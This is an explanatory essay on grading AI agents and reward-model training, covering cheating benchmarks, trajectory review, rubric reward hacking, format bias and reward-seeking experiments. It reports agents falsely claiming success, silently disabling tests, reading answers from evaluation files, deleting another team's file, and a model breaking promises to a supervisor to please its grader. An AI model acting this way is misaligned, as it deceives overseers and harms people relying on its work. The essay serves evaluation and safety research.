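These tests are fairer than AM-Bench's tasks with missing constraints, because a careful agent can see that a phrase like "the old one" fits several objects and has a reason to ask. The benchmark still counts only one action per task as correct, and Ji and colleagues accept that agents may choose a defensible alternative. The models tested were also fairly small or old, so the rates are probably a poor guide to the leading agents of late 2026.

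The results also show why the evaluator has to grade the trajectory as well as the deliverable. An agent may delete the right file with a command broad enough to have deleted others. Although the final state looks correct, UnderSpecBench counts the run as a violation because the command appears in the log. But if three branches fit the description and the agent picks the right one by luck, the run still counts as a safe success. To catch this recklessness, a grader would have to check whether the agent had grounds for its choice.

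Ji and colleagues use a program to check whether the agent acted. They use a model grader only if the program finds no action, to classify the agent's final message as a question, a refusal or some other kind of stop. The message therefore never affects the verdict on what the agent did, and an agent that refuses in words but acts anyway is still recorded as having acted. A human annotator agreed with the model grader on 85 of 100 cases.

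### Reading the trajectory

A clean report can also hide a violation in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them, or about 170 sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then disabled them without saying so.

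In capability tests, graders who don't read the trajectory can overestimate how dangerous a model is. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and points out in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that a model may appear to have a capability when it has only exploited a flaw in the task.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much cheating raised pass rates on 23 cybersecurity tasks with 22 models, and audited 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answer from the evaluation's own files. Strict instructions and the threat of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the audit was still necessary.

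Asking an agent whether it cheated does not replace checking its work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in one set of the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

A grader can read trajectories and still follow Anthropic's advice to grade results instead of routes, because it is looking only for forbidden steps. An unusual but permitted route should lose no marks.

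*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared extra hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a model judge as ways to detect agents exploiting loopholes in programming tasks. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This avoids the judge's errors, but it can catch only the violations the designer planned for.

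NIST (2025), the US standards agency, encourages evaluators to look for cheating and to use software that analyses transcripts. In its own review, people confirmed every case of successful cheating that NIST reported, which guards against false alarms. The software could still have missed cases, so NIST describes its figures as detections rather than true rates. Evaluators can estimate how many cases the software missed by having people read a random sample of the transcripts it cleared.

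### How Gray Swan counts cheating

Models are hard to compare when one edits a scoring script, another deletes a colleague's file and a third writes a misleading report. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, deals with this by giving every run a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent cheated. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

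The definition of cheating depends on what the act did to the task, so the form of the output doesn't matter. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. That run counts the same as one in which an agent altered its own score.

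| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be chance, but the gap between either model and the bottom two is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though according to Faisal it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

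A yes-or-no verdict makes unlike behaviours easy to count but doesn't record how serious they are. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each incident on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and on deception, meaning what it did to hide this. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both. Deleting the file would score high on overreach, while falsely claiming that the tests had passed would score high on deception. However, graders have to agree on the degree of each, which is harder than agreeing on whether a violation happened.

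Both methods need clear rules. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra was told it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs, which looks like cheating. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five runs. Many of the original verdicts may have been false alarms, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. But Astra never disclosed in its final output that it had used the engine, and a user would want to know that however "ability" is defined.

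A cheating rate also needs a completion rate beside it, because an agent that did nothing would never cheat.

### Averages and worst cases

A company choosing an agent for office work can reasonably average each agent's scores on messages, spreadsheets and slide decks, weighted by how often staff need each, so a weak score on decks matters little if staff rarely ask for them.

The same calculation can hide a safety problem. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of chat answers, 2% of files and 20% of tool calls, and that these make up 90%, 8% and 2% of its use:

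Average = 0.90 × 1% + 0.08 × 2% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 1.5%

The weighted average is a fair estimate of how often ordinary users would run into a violation. But someone who wants the model to break the rule can choose tool calls every time and will succeed 20% of the time. The evaluator should report the violation rate for the worst form of output when people may seek out the weakness, or when a single failure would be catastrophic. For accidental harm, the weighted average is more useful if the weights also reflect how much damage each kind of violation does.

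Gray Swan's cheating score has the same limitation. An average of 4% over 25 scenarios could come from an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in a single scenario and never in the others. The second agent is safe for most work but unreliable for one kind, so a buyer should look at the results for each environment, which Gray Swan also publishes.

Repeated attempts matter for similar reasons. The tracker measures safeguards against misuse as the chance that they fail within one attempt, which is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra on biological weapons. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one failure in 15 attempts would be:

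1 − (1 − 0.029)¹⁵ ≈ 36%

This is only a rough guide, because some requests may fail every time and real attempts are therefore not independent. But it shows that a low rate per attempt can be much less reassuring when someone can keep trying.

Tests for dangerous capabilities need to let the model answer in the form in which it does best. Requiring JSON lowered some models' maths scores, and evaluators who required it in a test of dangerous knowledge might wrongly conclude that a model lacked that knowledge. People who wanted the knowledge would ask for it in prose.

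Picking the form of output with the worst result makes chance more of a problem. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of runs whatever the form of output, and the evaluator tests ten forms with 20 runs each. There is about a 54% chance that at least one form will show a violation rate of 15% or more. Before reporting a worst case, the evaluator should run that form again and use only the new runs to estimate its rate.

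## What happens when models are trained on format-sensitive grades

Developers use graders to train models as well as to compare them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. A grader's slight preference for tidy slides can do more harm in training than in a ranking, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, and tidying slides is usually easier than finding the right answer.

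### How selection magnifies a small bonus

The simplest way to optimise against a grader is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n outputs and the grader picks the one it scores highest. If the score is substance plus a bonus of a few points for style, the bonus will rarely change the order of two agents that differ by 20 points in substance.

But 16 attempts at the March request by one agent will be much more alike. Say their substance has a standard deviation of 3 points and their style bonus one of 4, and the two are unrelated and normally distributed. The total score then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning attempt scores nearly 9 points above average. Substance and style contribute in proportion to their variances:

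Gain in substance = 1.77 × 3² / 5 ≈ 3.2

Gain in style = 1.77 × 4² / 5 ≈ 5.7

Selecting attempts with a grader that ignored style would have gained 1.77 × 3 = 5.3 points of substance. If the correlation between style and substance across the agent's attempts is below −0.75, the winner will on average be worse in substance than an attempt picked at random.

Best-of-n can only choose among outputs that the model already writes. Training can go further, because it makes the highest-graded style more common and then samples again from the updated model. Substance may stop improving when the model reaches the limit of what it knows, but the model can nearly always add more formatting, such as headings.

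### From Lists to Emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced format bias from graders' preferences to trained models. In existing comparison datasets, both people and GPT-4 tended to choose answers that were longer or had more bold text, lists, exclamation marks or agreeable openings such as "Sure". These preferences were generally stronger in GPT-4, which, unlike people, also favoured emojis and links.

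The chosen answers may also have been better in other ways, so the researchers also removed one feature at a time from 200 answers that had it and had graders compare the two versions. The table shows how often three of the graders preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. FsfairX and ArmoRM are reward models.

| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | FsfairX | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
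| Lists | 75.8% | 68.5% | 50.5% |
| Emojis | 86.8% | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 28.5% | 34.5% |
| Links | 87.3% | 64.5% | 27.0% |
| Agreeable opening | 88.8% | 59.5% | 28.5% |

All three strongly preferred bold text but disagreed about most other features, so models trained against different ones would learn different styles. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, had almost no preference about lists. Fixing other biases doesn't necessarily fix a bias toward lists. Other researchers retrained FsfairX to remove several biases, and their version preferred lists even more often (84%).

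Very little data can teach a reward model to prefer a format. Zhang and colleagues trained one on comparisons with no bold text or lists, and it preferred lists 51% of the time. When they added comparisons in which the version with a list always won, its preference for lists rose to 71.5% with 0.14% of the data and 77.5% with 0.7%. Making 0.7% of the data similar comparisons for bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The added pairs differed only in format, which makes the pattern unusually easy to learn. A similar share of ordinary biased votes would probably have less effect.

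They then used a reward model with both biases to select and train. Best-of-n selection raised the share of a model's answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training had a larger effect on a second model, which had rarely used bold text:

| Training method | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Win rate on AlpacaEval | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
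| Before this training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| One batch of graded answers | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| New answers graded in three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| Continuous reinforcement learning (PPO) | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Formatting increased most when the model kept writing new answers for the grader to score, as one would expect if training finds whatever raises the grade. The win rates adjust for length but not for bold text or lists, and the judge was a version of GPT-4, so some of the improvement may reflect the judge's bias toward formatting. Scores on school maths, which has known answers, changed much less.

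To reduce the bias, Zhang and colleagues built a reward model with two outputs, A for quality and D for format. The sum A + D has to predict which answer won. A second term in the training objective, which the training tries to make small, separates the two:

|correlation of A with the format count| − correlation of D with the format count

The format count is the number of bold words or list items. Training pushes A to be unrelated to formatting and D to track it, so the developer can then use A alone. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on a standard test of reward models stayed about the same or improved. Deleting every comparison that contained formatting also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

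Like the style adjustment of rankings, the method works only for features that a program can count. The researchers also used the corrected reward model to rank existing models, not to train a new one, so the experiment doesn't show how well the correction keeps working when a model is trained to maximise the corrected reward.

### When rubric scores rise and quality falls

In several 2026 experiments, training raised rubric scores while independent measures of quality fell, even though rubrics should leave less room for this because each criterion is specific.

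In one experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a fairly accurate grader scored a small model's answers to medical questions, and the model was trained on those scores. Three leading models then compared its answers from before and after training. They preferred the later answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but the earlier answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

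About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, so adding material usually raised the score. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that the model met rose by 35 percentage points, compared with 6 for style and communication criteria. In this case, the model seems to have learned to include more rather than to format better.

When the grader was GPT-4o mini, which is cheaper and weaker, the model being trained also increasingly exploited grading mistakes. Early in training, the three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader had newly credited, weighted by points, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

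Formatting played a more obvious part in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o mini graded the model's answers during training, and every 20 steps the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers to separate questions. On medical questions, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o mini gave kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content. By then, every science answer ran to the length limit.

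*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger gap in medical advice. Training raised a model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. Physicians had also written criteria for whether an answer made the right decision for the user. These were not part of the training, and the model's score on them fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

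The two papers on medical training disagree about the cause. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes the problem to rubrics that list what to include but omit most of what to avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up points, because a model can make up for missing the key decision by meeting several easy criteria. When its researchers kept the same criteria but gave credit only for meeting a whole group of them, the physicians' score recovered to 34.9, regaining about a third of the loss. Adding up points therefore seems to be part of the problem, but the rubrics' omissions could explain much of the remaining loss.

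### A planted format bonus

These experiments can't isolate the effect of format, because real graders have several biases at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced a known bias by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a particular structure. They tracked the score with and without the bonus.

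On instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit the bonus after about 300 steps. Its score on a separate instruction-following test fell from 31.7 before training to 27.3 after, while a model trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On health questions, the model never exploited the same kind of bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the structure was too rare in medical answers for the model to learn that it earned the bonus.

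If they are right, a grader's bias toward a format is most dangerous when the model already uses that format some of the time. Headings and bulleted lists would be riskier than a layout it rarely uses, even if the grader gave the same bonus for each.

### Where rubrics held up

Rubric training can also produce real improvements on open-ended documents. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics that another model extracted from published papers. Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing its plans with the untrained model's, and preferred the trained model's for 70% of research goals. They also approved 84% of the rubric criteria. The grader used in training was a frozen copy of the untrained model, so a strong grader isn't always necessary.

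In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness rose by 16 points in creative and general writing but fell by 29 in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue. The researchers could not explain why writing was the exception, but they suggest that the model may have worked new material into its writing instead of tacking it on.

A developer can't tell from length alone which kind of result they have. *O-Researcher* (2026) describes a model trained to write research reports with a reward based 60% on a judge's view of quality, 20% on tool use and 20% on correct formatting. Its reports grew steadily longer, which its developers took as a sign of more detail. They may be right, but the medical answers also grew longer as they got worse.

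None of these experiments trained agents to make workbooks or slide decks. Graders see less of such files and find them harder to check, so I expect the problem to be at least as bad when agents are trained to make them.

### Models that try to please their grader

A model can pick up a format as a habit, or it can work out what its grader wants and supply it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied the second possibility, which they call reward-seeking. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The measure is:

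Gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it)

A model that ignored its grader's preferences would have a gap of zero or less, and one that always followed them would have a gap of 100 points. The main results use an odds-based version of this measure so that styles the model almost always or almost never used can still be compared.

Across three coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions sided with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership more than earlier ones did. Their preferences between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. In an honesty test, a late version broke a promise to its supervisor in 87% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version broke the promise in 40% and 24%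 of runs, respectively.

Quotation marks are a matter of presentation, so this is some evidence that training can make a model more likely to adopt a style because it thinks the grader wants it. If such a model believed that graders like slide decks, it might send the shop's owner a deck even if a message would be more useful.

The experiment does not show that o3's real graders favoured any format, or that the released model makes its work look better to win points. The researchers planted the beliefs, tested only coding environments, and limit their claims to such environments. A model can also overuse headings without seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, explains that a model can exploit a grader through a narrow habit without reasoning about what the grader rewards.

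A habit of presentation should show up wherever the model works. A reward-seeking model, however, may present its work differently when the context suggests the work will be graded, which would make a benchmark a poor guide to what users receive.

### What helps

Limits on length are easy to apply and stop the most obvious padding, but a short answer can still leave out the decision that matters. In early runs, Goel and colleagues saw plans grow much longer, so they let the model reason at any length but penalised final plans that exceeded a strict limit. The experts preferred the resulting plans, which is encouraging, although the comparison did not isolate the effect of the limit. In the medical experiment, a tighter limit made answers 42% shorter but raised the physicians' score only from 26.0 to 27.1.

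Developers could also rewrite every output in one plain format before grading it, so that bold text and colours don't affect the grade. None of the experiments above tested this. It should work best against a grader that rewards formatting itself, but it would not remove the reward for extra content. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, while naming an extra item without discussing it added 7.3, so a rewrite would probably have done little there. The rewriting model might also fix mistakes or drop caveats, and training would no longer reward a useful layout, though a developer could add a separate pass/fail check for legibility.

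An advantage of this kind of check is that its influence on training soon fades. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained a model to write research reports, and the reward for correct format reached its maximum early and gave little incentive after that. Switching off a separate reward for citations halfway through training did not lower the average score on four benchmarks, which was 61.2 with the reward switched off and 60.6 with it left on.

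Changing the rubric during training makes shortcuts less reliable. Yang and colleagues randomly ignored some criteria at each step, but ignored the same ones for every answer to a given question so that the scores stayed comparable. With about half the criteria ignored, Claude's average score late in training was 57.4% on science and 30.1% on medicine, compared with 50.4% and 28.2% under the fixed rubric. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the fixed rubric. Peak scores were similar with both methods, so stopping fixed-rubric training near its peak would have achieved about as much.

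Developers can also track the parts of a score instead of only the total. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some parts fell as the total rose. Comparing outputs with each other on each part separately made improvement more stable.

To know when to stop training, a developer needs a measure that the training doesn't optimise. A stronger model can check outputs frequently, as Claude did, but it may share the training grader's bias toward formatting. People should therefore review a sample at intervals, using tasks and criteria kept out of training. They need enough time and source material to check the substance.

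Evaluators should ask which graders and rubrics a developer trained against, and avoid using them to compare that developer's models with others. They should also rerun the twin and planted-error tests on the trained model's own outputs, because the model may have learned to exploit a grader weakness that the original test files did not reveal.
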